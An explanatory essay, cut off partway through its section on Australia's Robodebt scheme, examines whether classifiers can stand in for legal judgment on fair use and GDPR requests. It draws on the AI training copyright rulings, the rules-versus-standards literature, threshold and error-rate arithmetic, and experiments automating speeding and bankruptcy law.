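# Can a classifier stand in for legal judgment on privacy and copyright requests?

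## Rules, standards and what a classifier does with a request

Online platforms and AI systems receive far more requests involving privacy or copyright than any legal department could read. A user might ask a chatbot for the lyrics of a song, upload a video that includes ten seconds of a film, or demand that a search engine stop showing an old news story under his name. Because there are so many requests, a classifier usually makes the first decision. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. The law governing these requests often requires a judge or an official to weigh the circumstances, many of which don't appear in the request.

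Whether a chatbot can lawfully answer a message can depend on who sent it and why, even when the wording is identical. Suppose a message asks for the full second verse of a recent hit. If the sender is a critic who will print the verse in an essay and analyze it line by line, US copyright law would probably excuse the copying. If the sender wants to print the verse on mugs and sell them, the copying is almost certainly an infringement. Or suppose a message asks for a named woman's home address. European data protection law may well let a service answer a lawyer who has to serve court papers on her, but it does not let the service answer the violent former partner she moved to get away from.

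Legal theory distinguishes rules from standards. A rule is a norm whose content the lawmaker settles before a case arises. With a speed limit, for example, little is left to argue about once the court knows how fast the car was going. A standard is a norm whose content the judge settles while applying it to the facts, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Many norms fall between the two, and scholars dispute how far anyone can turn a standard into a rule that a machine could apply.

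One jurisdiction may settle a question with a rule and another with a standard, as the European Union and the United States do on whether a company may train an AI model on other people's texts. In the European Union, according to Yamada's *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026), commercial text and data mining is lawful unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the work. For online material the reservation has to be machine-readable, so a web crawler can check for it. The United States has no equivalent provision, and a crawler cannot look up whether training is lawful there. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) recounts that the Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that each case needs an analysis under all four factors of the fair use test.

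### The fair use factors and the AI training cases

Fair use is the US exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. A court considers the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of the work the user took and how important that part is; and the effect on the work's value or potential market. The statute gives these factors no weights and sets no passing score, so courts decide case by case how much each factor counts. Under "purpose", they mainly ask whether the use is transformative, roughly meaning that it does something new with the work instead of substituting for it.

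Courts have now applied this test to AI training in three cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train its Claude models, some bought second-hand and scanned, others allegedly downloaded by the million from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he applied the factors separately to training and to Anthropic's permanent library, and within the library he separated the purchased copies from the pirated ones. Training passed because Alsup considered it similar to a reader absorbing many books in the hope of writing one, and he noted that nobody had alleged that Claude gave users infringing text. The scanned library also passed, because digitising a purchased book saves space and makes it searchable without putting a new copy into circulation.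 The pirated library failed on every factor. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, with final approval on 20 July 2026, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models on books from "shadow libraries", online collections that ignore copyright. Chhabria also found training to be fair use, but for different reasons, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* shows. Alsup had ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated books, but the pirated source did little to change Chhabria's view of Meta's purpose. Chhabria also thought the harm from a flood of new competing works, or "market dilution", was highly relevant, while Alsup had declined to count it. Meta won because the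 authors had brought no meaningful evidence of this harm. Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer, reproduces the key passage, in which the judge confines the result to "this record". Meta might have lost over the same books and model if the authors had presented good economic evidence.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned an older sort of AI, a legal search engine that answered questions with passages from judicial opinions and generated no text. Ross trained it on material built from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, write for each point of law in a case. A federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the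 dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw, in order to compete with it. Ross had argued that its users never saw a headnote, only public court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the court accepted that training was a slightly different use but found it "minimally transformative, at best".

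Set side by side, the rulings look like this. "For" means that the factor favoured fair use.

| Use | Purpose | Nature of work | Amount | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*: training | For | Against | For | For | Fair |
| *Bartz*: library of purchased books | For | Against | For | Neutral | Fair |
| *Bartz*: library of pirated books | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair |
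| *Kadrey*: training | For | Against | For | For, for want of evidence | Fair |
| *Ross*: trial court, 2025 | Against | For | For | Against | Not fair |
| *Ross*: appeal, 2026 | Against | Slightly for | Against | Against | Not fair |

Counting the factors on each side does not decide a fair use case. Ross won two of the four factors at trial but still lost because, as the law firm Klehr Harrison notes, the judge considered market effect the most important factor, followed by purpose. The appeal judges seem to have had similar priorities. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross appeal*, report that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

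The "amount" column looks the easiest for a machine to measure, but the outcomes do not track how much was copied. Anthropic and Meta copied entire books, and the factor favoured them. Brinsa reports that Ross pointed out it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The appeal court was not persuaded, because Ross had some ten million free judicial opinions to draw on and did not need the headnotes. Yet the same court let stand a ruling that a for-profit company was probably entitled to publish technical standards in full. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge reasoned that the law had incorporated those standards in full and that the company's purpose was public access to the law. The legal test is whether the user took more than a legitimate purpose called for, and a percentage is at best a proxy for that.

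Judges do not always agree on the answer, and they sometimes change their minds. In 2023 the trial judge in *Ross*, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to decide the case without a jury because facts were in dispute, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. In his District of Delaware opinion of February 2025, he changed course and ruled for Thomson Reuters on most points. The appeal court upheld his result but reached the opposite conclusion on the amount factor. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeal court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be worded in only a few ways. Other suits over training, including *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, are still pending, according to Yamada.

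### The GDPR's lawful grounds

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the request for the home address. Processing personal data, which includes disclosing an address, is unlawful unless one of six grounds in Article 6 covers it. The woman may have consented. A courier may need the address to perform a contract with her, or her employer may have a legal obligation to report it to the tax office. An ambulance crew may need it to protect her vital interests, in practice her life or health. A public authority may need it for a task in the public interest, such as keeping the electoral roll.

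The remaining ground is legitimate interests, and it is the one that most resembles fair use. It applies where the processing is necessary for an interest that the data holder or some third party pursues, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned override it, with particular care for children. Courts and regulators apply it in three steps:

1. Purpose: is there an interest, and is it a lawful and real one?
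2. Necessity: does the interest require these data, or would something less intrusive do?
3. Balance: do the person's own interests and rights, including what she could reasonably expect, outweigh it?

A disclosure has to pass all three steps. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied them in turn in *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a case about just this kind of request, under an older directive with nearly the same wording. A taxi passenger in Riga had opened a door into a passing trolleybus. The trolleybus company wanted to sue and asked the police for the passenger's name, identity number and address, but the police gave only the name. The court held that wanting to sue over damaged property is a legitimate interest. It also accepted that the company needed more than a name, because a name alone would not identify the passenger well enough to bring a claim. It left the balance to the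 national courts but gave some guidance. It could matter whether the data were already public, and the passenger's being a minor did not by itself seem to justify a refusal. EU law thus allowed the police to hand over the address but did not require them to.

The reasoning there depends entirely on facts about the accident, the planned lawsuit and the passenger. The lawyer with court papers to serve can point to similar facts. The violent former partner has no legitimate interest, and if he invents one, the balance goes against him once anyone knows the history. A system given only "What is her address?" has no facts from which to identify a legitimate interest, which is the first step.

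### Labels, scores and thresholds

In a footnote in *Ross*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves explains that developers give a program examples of inputs paired with outputs, and that by analysing enough of them it learns which outputs go with which inputs. The output in each pair is the label, the answer that the developers treat as correct. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, and marked every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passages were most often those that Westlaw's editors had already linked to the headnote on which the question was based. Much of what the software learned about relevance therefore came indirectly from the editors' judgment.

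Labels always reflect somebody's judgment. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example of a guard model, a classifier that screens the prompts or responses of an AI system. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, listed risk categories, which became the classes, and wrote guidelines for what separated safe from unsafe within each. An in-house team then labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and by category. The researchers trained a small language model on three quarters of these and kept the rest for testing. For each new conversation, the model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word is the score.

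A classifier's score leads to a decision only once someone picks a threshold. Suppose the score estimates how likely a request is to be unlawful, and the system refuses every request that scores at or above the threshold. The system can then err by blocking a lawful request (a false refusal) or by letting an unlawful one through (a missed violation). The invented but plausible figures below show how a decent but imperfect classifier might handle 1,000 requests, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are not.

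| Refuse at a score of | False refusals (of 900 lawful) | Missed violations (of 100 unlawful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 9 | 60 |
| 0.5 or more | 90 | 20 |
| 0.2 or more | 270 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 means refusing every request that scores in between, all of which were previously granted. Here, that correctly refuses 15 more unlawful requests but wrongly refuses 180 more lawful ones. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, so moving it can't reduce both kinds of error at once. Only a classifier that better separates lawful from unlawful requests can do that.

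In the middle row, the classifier catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 10 percent of lawful requests, yet 90 of its 170 refusals are wrong. When most requests are lawful, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones.

When the company chooses the threshold, it decides in advance which error is worse for every request. Once the model's weights and the threshold are fixed, the same input always gets the same answer, barring deliberate randomness. The finished classifier is a rule rather than a standard because its content is complete before a request arrives, even if it is too complex for anyone to write out or its makers had a standard in mind when they labelled the examples.

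### The limit that missing facts set

Better training can push the two groups of scores further apart, but only as far as the inputs differ. Suppose 100 people send the identical message asking for the second verse of the song, and the copying would be lawful for 30 of them and unlawful for 70, for reasons that are not in the message. The classifier gives all 100 the same score, so it has to treat them alike. The fewest errors it can make is 30, by refusing everyone, and all 30 would be false refusals. Granting every request would miss 70 violations.

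Tossing a coin does not help. Let p be the share of lawful requests among those that look the same. Refusing everything gives an error rate of p, and granting everything gives 1 − p. A system that refuses a random fraction q of them has an expected error rate of

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p),

which is a weighted average of the other two and so never lower than the smaller one. For identical inputs, then, the minimum error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is worst at p = 0.5, where the classifier does no better than chance, and it vanishes only where all the lookalikes deserve the same answer. Averaged over all the different inputs a system receives, each in proportion to how often it comes up, this minimum is what statisticians call the Bayes error rate. A larger model or ten times as many labelled examples will not lower it, because it depends on what the input leaves out and on nothing inside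 the model.

Counting errors treats a missed violation and a false refusal as equally bad, but few people would agree when the request is for a home address. If a missed violation does c times as much harm as a false refusal, the least harmful policy is to grant requests only when p, the share that are lawful, exceeds c/(1 + c). If giving an address to a stalker does 100 times as much harm as refusing a lawyer with a lawful request, the system should refuse unless more than about 99 percent of such requests are lawful. At 97 percent, it would refuse 97 lawful requests for every three unlawful ones it stopped. That may be the right policy, but it means a system can have a very high rate of false refusals while working exactly as its designers intended.

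Testing can also fail to reveal this limit. Suppose the people who label the test data see only the message, as the classifier does. They will probably mark all 100 song requests as violations, since most are. If they do, a classifier that refuses all 100 scores 100 percent, even though 30 of the people it refuses have a lawful purpose. An accuracy figure for a privacy or copyright classifier means little without knowing what facts the labellers had and whether they applied the law or a company's guidelines.

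All of this holds for a fixed input, but a chatbot can add to its input by asking what the verse is for. Suppose 40 of the 100 answer that they are writing criticism, and 27 of these have a lawful use in mind, while only 3 of the other 60 do. Granting the 40 requests and refusing the 60 makes 16 errors (13 wrong grants and 3 wrong refusals) instead of 30. As long as the same people keep asking, more information can never raise the minimum number of errors, because the system could always ignore it.

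Much depends on whether the answers are true. Once people learn that answering "criticism" gets a request granted, all 100 will say it and the minimum is back at 30. Facts that the system can look up are harder to fake. It can check a register of licences to see whether the mug seller has paid, and a court docket to see whether the lawyer's case exists. But each check takes time and money, and asking all users who they are and what they intend to do means gathering more personal data, which the GDPR also regulates.

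Some facts cannot be looked up when a classifier decides. A use's effect on the market may not show until long afterwards, and in *Kadrey* the market factor depended on evidence that the parties had to produce in litigation and that the plaintiffs never produced. Complete facts do not guarantee a settled answer either, as Judge Bibas's two rulings in one case suggest. Where courts would divide on the same facts, the correct label is itself uncertain, which adds to any uncertainty caused by missing facts.

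## The dispute over turning legal standards into machine rules

A company that lets a classifier decide questions of fair use or legitimate interests replaces a standard with a rule. Legal scholars debated when to do this long before machines could, and much of the debate starts from cost. Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule typically costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the answers in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because every judge, and everyone wondering what the law allows, has to work them out again. Creating the law is a one-time cost, but applying it costs something in every case, so the cheaper choice depends on how often the question arises.

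Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 10,000 to write and 10 to apply. Over n cases, the rule costs 100,000 + n and the standard costs 10,000 + 10n. The totals are equal at 10,000 cases, and after that the rule is cheaper.

| Cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
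| 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 10,010,000 |

The value of specifying a rule in advance depends on how often people do what it governs, which can be far more often than they sue over it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of dry cleaning fluids. Many small shops use them, and few could work out the environmental effects for themselves, so a lawmaker should specify in advance how to dispose of them. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study might never be worth doing. Fair use looks more like the dry cleaning case, since people constantly post clips and quotations and courts see very few of them.

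But the table's figures are for a single rule that fits every case. Kaplow adds that standards do best when behaviour varies so much that any particular scenario is rare. If a million requests fall into 1,000 kinds and each kind needs its own rule, writing and applying the rules costs 101 million, compared with about 10 million for the single standard.

The table also leaves out mistakes. If each wrong decision does 100 worth of harm, and the rule gets ten more cases wrong in every hundred than the standard does, the extra errors add 10 to the rule's cost per case, for a total of 11. The standard is then cheaper at any volume. But Kaplow warns against assuming that standards are always more accurate. Nobody commissions expert studies for a small dispute, and a detailed tax code draws finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay. Similarly, a moderator with thirty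 seconds per video may not actually be applying the fair use standard.

### What cheap prediction would change

Computers could lower either of these costs, and scholars disagree about which. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect machines to make detailed rules cheap to write. Lawmakers would set a goal, such as safe roads, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands, one for each possible situation. When someone faced a legal choice, the machine would send them the command for their situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to context as a standard. In the example above, if a machine could write each of the 1,000 rules for 1,000 instead of 100,000, the catalogue would cost 2 million over a million requests, much less than the standard.

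In *Law's Algorithm*, McGinnis and Wasick (2014) conclude nearly the opposite, that computation makes standards more attractive. McGinnis explains why in *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* (Law & Liberty), using the example of Montana, which once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A lot of litigation followed, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. McGinnis suggests that an app could soon use past decisions, the weather, the road and the time of day to predict what speed a court would call reasonable. Drivers would then have fair notice, and the law could stay flexible. If such tools cut the cost of applying the standard from 10 per case to 1, the standard would be cheaper than the single rule at any volume.

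A driver might see the same number on the dashboard under either proposal, but its legal force would differ. A micro-directive is the law, so a driver who obeys it has complied. The app only predicts how a court would rule, and the court can disagree. A platform's classifier falls between the two. Its output is legally only the company's guess about the law, but it works like a command for a user whose video is removed, unless she can get the decision reversed.

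### Objections to automating a standard

Burk (2019), in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, doubts that a machine could apply fair use. He grants that some copyright exceptions might be programmable. US law lets a government body or a nonprofit farming organisation have music performed at its agricultural fair, and Burk can imagine software using location data and event calendars to check whether this exception applies. He finds it much harder to imagine a program that could tell how a use affects the potential market for a work, or whether a short excerpt is the "heart" of a book, which courts have counted against fair use. Software can count the words copied, but someone still has to decide how much weight the count deserves. Someone also has to choose the market model and data used to measure market harm. Burk regards these as policy choices that automation hands to engineers whom the public cannot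 hold to account.

With machine learning, nobody has to write the four factors out as code. The program finds patterns in decided cases and looks for the same patterns in new ones. Burk argues that a pattern is not a legal judgment. Data mining once found a strong correlation between the S&P 500 share index and butter production in Bangladesh, and a person had to recognize that it was meaningless. A fair use classifier could likewise rely on a feature that only happened to coincide with winning in past cases.

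Burk worries most that users would adapt to whatever the software lets through and, over time, might come to believe that this is what the law allows. There is some evidence that users adapt. Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film, described privately uploading test clips to YouTube for about a week to see which ones its copyright system flagged. To avoid detection, he then chose the length of his clips, the order of his shots and even which studios' films to discuss. His account shows that a filter changed what one creator made, but not that courts or the public changed their idea of fair use, which is the larger part of Burk's claim.

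The law can also change to suit the machine. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines the test for negligence in US law, which asks whether someone acted as a reasonably prudent person would have. Sheppard points out that the test's vagueness, usually assumed to make it hard to automate, also leaves room for rival interpretations, some of which are easy to compute. One equates reasonable conduct with average conduct. Another, the Learned Hand test, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If a handrail costs 50 and would prevent a one percent chance of a 10,000 injury, leaving it out is negligent, because the expected loss is 100.

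Sheppard expects people who want automation to favour formulaic readings of legal standards because they are cheaper to build, even where most lawyers would reject them. Defining "reasonable" as average behaviour has the obvious flaw that speeding becomes reasonable if most drivers on a road do it. In copyright, the same temptation would be to treat "short" as meaning "fair". Sheppard thinks better technology will eventually make mainstream interpretations affordable too. Even then, a machine would take over the role that ordinary citizens now have on juries of deciding what counts as reasonable.

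A similar argument arose in data protection law over the draft GDPR, which required "privacy by design", meaning that developers should build privacy into a system from the start. Koops and Leenes (2013), in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, identified five complications with having software enforce the legal requirements itself, and concluded that the provision should not be read as requiring this. They thought regulators would do better to foster the right mindset in the people who build and run the systems.

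Their conclusion does not rule out automating parts of the job. Software can easily delete a file after 30 days or stop the sales team from opening medical records. But the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for their purpose, and somebody must first decide that this means 30 days. The difficulty remains in the final text of the GDPR, whose article on data protection by design requires "appropriate" measures in light of the risks, the cost and the context, so the duty to build in compliance is itself a standard.

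Endicott and Yeung (2021) would object to many micro-directives even if the predictions were perfect. In *The Death of Law?*, they argue that government under law must treat people as able to decide and act for themselves, and that officials must be able to show the reasons on which they act for the community. One of their examples is a proposal to use the online behaviour of someone who died without a will to infer how that person would have wanted to divide the estate. They answer that the law of wills exists to give people the power to decide, and that a good guess about their preferences is no substitute for their decision. By the same reasoning, a system that correctly predicts that a woman would agree to release her address has not obtained her consent.

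Endicott and Yeung also discuss programs that would replace a court's ruling with a prediction drawn from its past rulings. A judge can give a general rule as the reason for a decision, whereas the program's output rests only on how similar cases came out. They would accept a machine that assessed whether someone was fit to drive, but not one that assessed whether someone was competent to vote. Their principles are about what the state may do, so they apply directly to an automated court or regulator. They have less force against a chatbot that refuses to print lyrics, since private companies routinely refuse requests without claiming to administer the law. The objection gets stronger if a legislature requires companies to filter, or if users have no practical way to go to court afterwards.

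### The case for automating fair use anyway

Yu (2020), in *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*, sets out the main objections to automated fair use and still argues for more of it. He reasons that developers can introduce it gradually, that automated copyright systems are already in use, that the technology is improving, and that machines can make decisions cheaply and at scale. His best argument may be that automated systems are already in use. Burk himself says that copyright filters typically make no allowance for exceptions such as fair use. The realistic alternative to a mediocre fair use classifier is therefore often a filter that ignores fair use. Suppose such a filter blocks 100 videos, 30 of which are lawful. A classifier that then released 20 of the lawful videos and 5 of the unlawful ones would cut the errors from 30 to 15.

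In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, the record company had demanded the removal of a 29-second video that a mother had posted of her baby dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeal court, held in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending such a demand. It added in passing that computer algorithms seemed a valid, good-faith way to handle large volumes of content, but according to Burk, it later withdrew that passage. Universal had checked the video by hand, so the case did not test whether an algorithm could consider fair use.

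One objection that Yu lists, the backward state of the technology, is weaker now than it was in 2020. Yu agreed with sceptics then that a computer's victory at *Jeopardy!* or Go did not show that it could judge fair use. Current language models can read the relevant opinions along with the video's transcript and caption, so limited reading ability is no longer much of an obstacle. But they still cannot take into account facts that nobody has given them.

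Yu's *Artificial Intelligence, the Law-Machine Interface, and Fair Use Automation* (2020) describes three ways to automate a legal standard. Programmers can translate the legal test into code, build a system whose decisions closely resemble human ones, or let a system reach its own decisions. Yu thinks humans and machines will probably share legal decisions for some time, so lawmakers need to settle who decides what and whose decision prevails when the two disagree.

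Christopher Sprigman, who reviewed Burk's essay for the online journal Jotwell in 2018, asks whether a more rule-like fair use would be worse. Fair use today is flexible, but only users with the means and motive to fight a federal lawsuit can rely on it in court. Crude rules that cost little to use might protect more people in practice. He thinks much would depend on who wrote the rules, whether users as well as copyright owners had a say, and whether anyone had to revise rules that turned out badly.

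### Whether past decisions can supply the labels

Training a machine to predict what a court would decide requires examples of the right answer, and court rulings are the obvious source. Burk cites Barton Beebe's empirical study of fair use opinions from 1978 to 2005 and Matthew Sag's 2012 study of how far outcomes could be predicted, and takes them to suggest that the results are neither random nor unpredictable. But patterns in past opinions may not be much use to a platform. For instance, if judges who find market harm usually reject fair use, that helps only someone who already knows whether there is market harm.

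There are also few examples to train on. McJohn and McJohn (2019) write in *Fair Use and Machine Learning* that courts have produced hundreds of reported fair use cases, while machine learning works best with larger numbers. Meta's team, by comparison, had nearly 14,000 labelled examples for Llama Guard. If a developer trained a classifier on 225 of 300 opinions and it got 60 of the other 75 right, its measured accuracy would be 80 percent, but with so small a test the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 88 percent. A separate figure for song lyrics or film clips might rest on a handful of cases.

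More opinions of the same sort would not solve the problem, because litigated cases are an unrepresentative sample of ordinary uses. For a use to reach a reported opinion, the owner has to notice it and care enough to sue. The user has to contest the claim instead of deleting the clip, and both sides have to be able to pay for the litigation. They must also fail to settle, which is more likely when each has some reason to expect to win. The invented figures below show how this selection can skew the data.

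| Kind of use | All uses | Lawful uses | Reported cases | Lawful uses among those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly lawful | 80,000 | 80,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Close | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Plainly unlawful | 10,000 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 85,000 | 116 | 58 |

Here 85 percent of all uses are lawful, but only half of those in reported cases are. Close uses make up 10 percent of all uses but 86 percent of the classifier's training data. A developer who knew the 85 percent figure could adjust the classifier's scores to match, and the usual correction would raise a score of 50 percent to 85 percent. That would be wrong for close uses, which are lawful only half the time. Weighting each kind of use by how common it is would work better, but the case reports do not record how common each kind is, and eight cases would still have to represent 80,000 plainly lawful uses.

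The classifier might still do better on ordinary requests than on litigated ones, since most ordinary requests are easier, but its score on litigated cases does not show whether it does. The same problem arises with legitimate interests under the GDPR. The case over the trolleybus accident in Riga reached the EU's highest court, but a company that refuses to give out an address usually publishes nothing from which a machine could learn.

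An opinion also describes its facts differently than a request does. By the time a judge writes, the parties have exchanged documents and argued about the market, and the judge has picked out the facts that explain the result. A classifier trained on those descriptions would have to classify uploads that come with only a title and perhaps a caption. A developer could train it on the original uploads instead, but it would then lack whatever the judge learned from the evidence.

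Labels can also go out of date. Burk notes that the Supreme Court added transformative use, which the 1976 statute does not mention, to the fair use test. Opinions from before generative AI could not settle whether large numbers of machine-written books count as market harm, and the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* disagreed about it within two days of each other. Developers can retrain a classifier after the courts rule on a new question, but until then past decisions may contain no answer for it to learn.

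McJohn and McJohn suggest other sources of labels. Developers could use the decisions that websites already make, but the classifier would then learn what websites remove, which may differ from what is unlawful. Burk, drawing on Sag, reports that users seldom challenge automated removals because a challenge costs so much more than the removal did, so a video may stay down only because its uploader gave up. Developers could also have a machine generate examples, but these need correct labels as much as real ones do.

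The remaining suggestion is to have people label examples, as they label street scenes for self-driving cars. This could fix the sampling problem, because developers could draw requests at random from ordinary traffic, including the routine ones that never reach a court. But for the labels to reflect the law, lawyers would have to find out and weigh the facts behind each request, which means applying the standard by hand. At the invented cost of 10 per case used at the start of this section, labelling 10,000 requests would cost 100,000, as much as writing the rule.

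## Automating plain rules in speeding, welfare and browser opt-outs

Programmers can automate the same plain rule very differently, even though plain rules should avoid many of these problems. Enforcing a speed limit requires only a comparison of two numbers, with no labelled examples or evidence about markets. In 2013 four academics, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, gave 52 programmers the same record of one drive, and the resulting programs issued anywhere from no tickets to hundreds.

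### One drive and 52 programs

The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius on a trip of about an hour, and the researchers supplied realistic speed limits for the route. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to finish. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". A second group also received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked, and a third received that specification plus a spoken briefing on it.

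Each student worked alone. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could collect over 500 tickets on the trip, along a route with at most two police cars on any given day. Students in the "letter of the law" group were especially likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

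Much of the spread arose because the speed limit doesn't specify how many offences a stretch of speeding amounts to. In an invented example, a car in a 50 mph zone produces twelve readings, one per second: 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 53, 57, 58, 56, 52, 49, 51. Here is what four reasonable programs would do with them.

| The program issues a ticket for | Tickets |
|---|---|
| every reading above 50 | 9 |
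| every unbroken stretch above 50 | 3 |
| every unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 |
| every unbroken stretch above 60 | 0 |

None of these programs has a bug. The first one would issue about twice as many tickets for the same driving if the sensor took two readings a second. Lawmakers had little reason to say whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty, because an officer with a radar gun takes a reading, stops the car and writes one ticket.

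The last two rows of the table reflect another choice. Police officers usually ignore the first 5 or 10 mph over the limit, and a programmer has to decide whether to copy them. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the meeting where the researchers presented the work, describes this as a choice between coding the letter of the law and coding its intent. The drive gave a reason for some tolerance, since hills pushed the car over the limit while the cruise control was set exactly to it. But a program that always allows an extra 5 mph in effect raises the limit to 55, and some drivers will drive at 55 once they notice.

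A legislature could answer both questions by writing the numbers into the law, as Germany later did for short excerpts in uploads. The researchers recommended something similar. They thought results would vary widely unless a legislature or police authority drafted a specification and tested the software thoroughly. They also warned against leaving the coding to contractors, because details that look minor turn out to require decisions by someone with the authority to make rules. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the session, pointed out the tax program TurboTax already contains many such decisions, and the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

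A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital may have a defence of necessity, but the car's computer records only the speed. Hartzog and colleagues point out that a program's designers have to make every decision about context in advance, whereas an officer at the roadside can ask why the driver was speeding. They would therefore have a human review flagged cases or hear appeals at some point after each automated step.

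They also defend inefficiency itself, arguing that lawmakers probably wrote many laws expecting patchy enforcement. This argument has some merit. If the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred, a fine of 200 costs drivers an average of 2 per speeding trip. A camera that catches every trip raises the average to 200, and a program that issues 500 tickets per trip raises it to 100,000, without any change in the law. But a legislature could lower the fine to restore the old level of punishment, and patchy enforcement has its own drawbacks. As they acknowledge, discretion lets officers treat some drivers worse than others, and automation can reduce that.

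According to Robohub, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

### Whether a lawyer on the team would help

An obvious remedy is to pair programmers with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested this by giving fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code to turn into a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to the circumstances they entered. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work, including the screens, the conversations and successive versions of the code.

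Most of the tools gave wrong legal advice, and they tended to make the law look stricter than it is. Even teams with a legal expert made these errors, because the two members approached the statute so differently that the code often left out what the lawyer knew. The participants did not notice the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

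The excerpt mixed clear provisions with ambiguous ones, so the study doesn't show how the teams would have done with clear provisions alone. There were also few teams, made up of students working to a short deadline. Escher and colleagues argue that many real legal tools are built under similar conditions. If so, involving a lawyer is a weak safeguard unless someone also tests the finished tool on cases with known answers.

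### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a rule even closer to arithmetic and used it against hundreds of thousands of people. It began as a pilot in 2015, moved online in 2016, and was supposed to find people who had been overpaid welfare because they had under-reported their earnings. The government stopped relying on the scheme's central calculation in November 2019.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount of an unemployment or student payment depended on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned a lot in June and nothing in July was entitled to a full payment in July. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. The scheme compared this total with what the person had reported. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided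 the employer's total evenly among the fortnights it covered and used that average to recalculate the payments.

In an example with invented figures, a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income, and then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The real formulas worked in much the same way. She was entitled to $500 in each fortnight without work, so she owes nothing. But her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50, so the software calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and owes $5,850.

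Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never vary. It can also give the right total for someone with uneven earnings who was on benefits all year, if every fortnight's income fell in the range where each extra dollar reduces the payment by the same amount. But people claim unemployment benefits because their work has stopped or is irregular, so averaging was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

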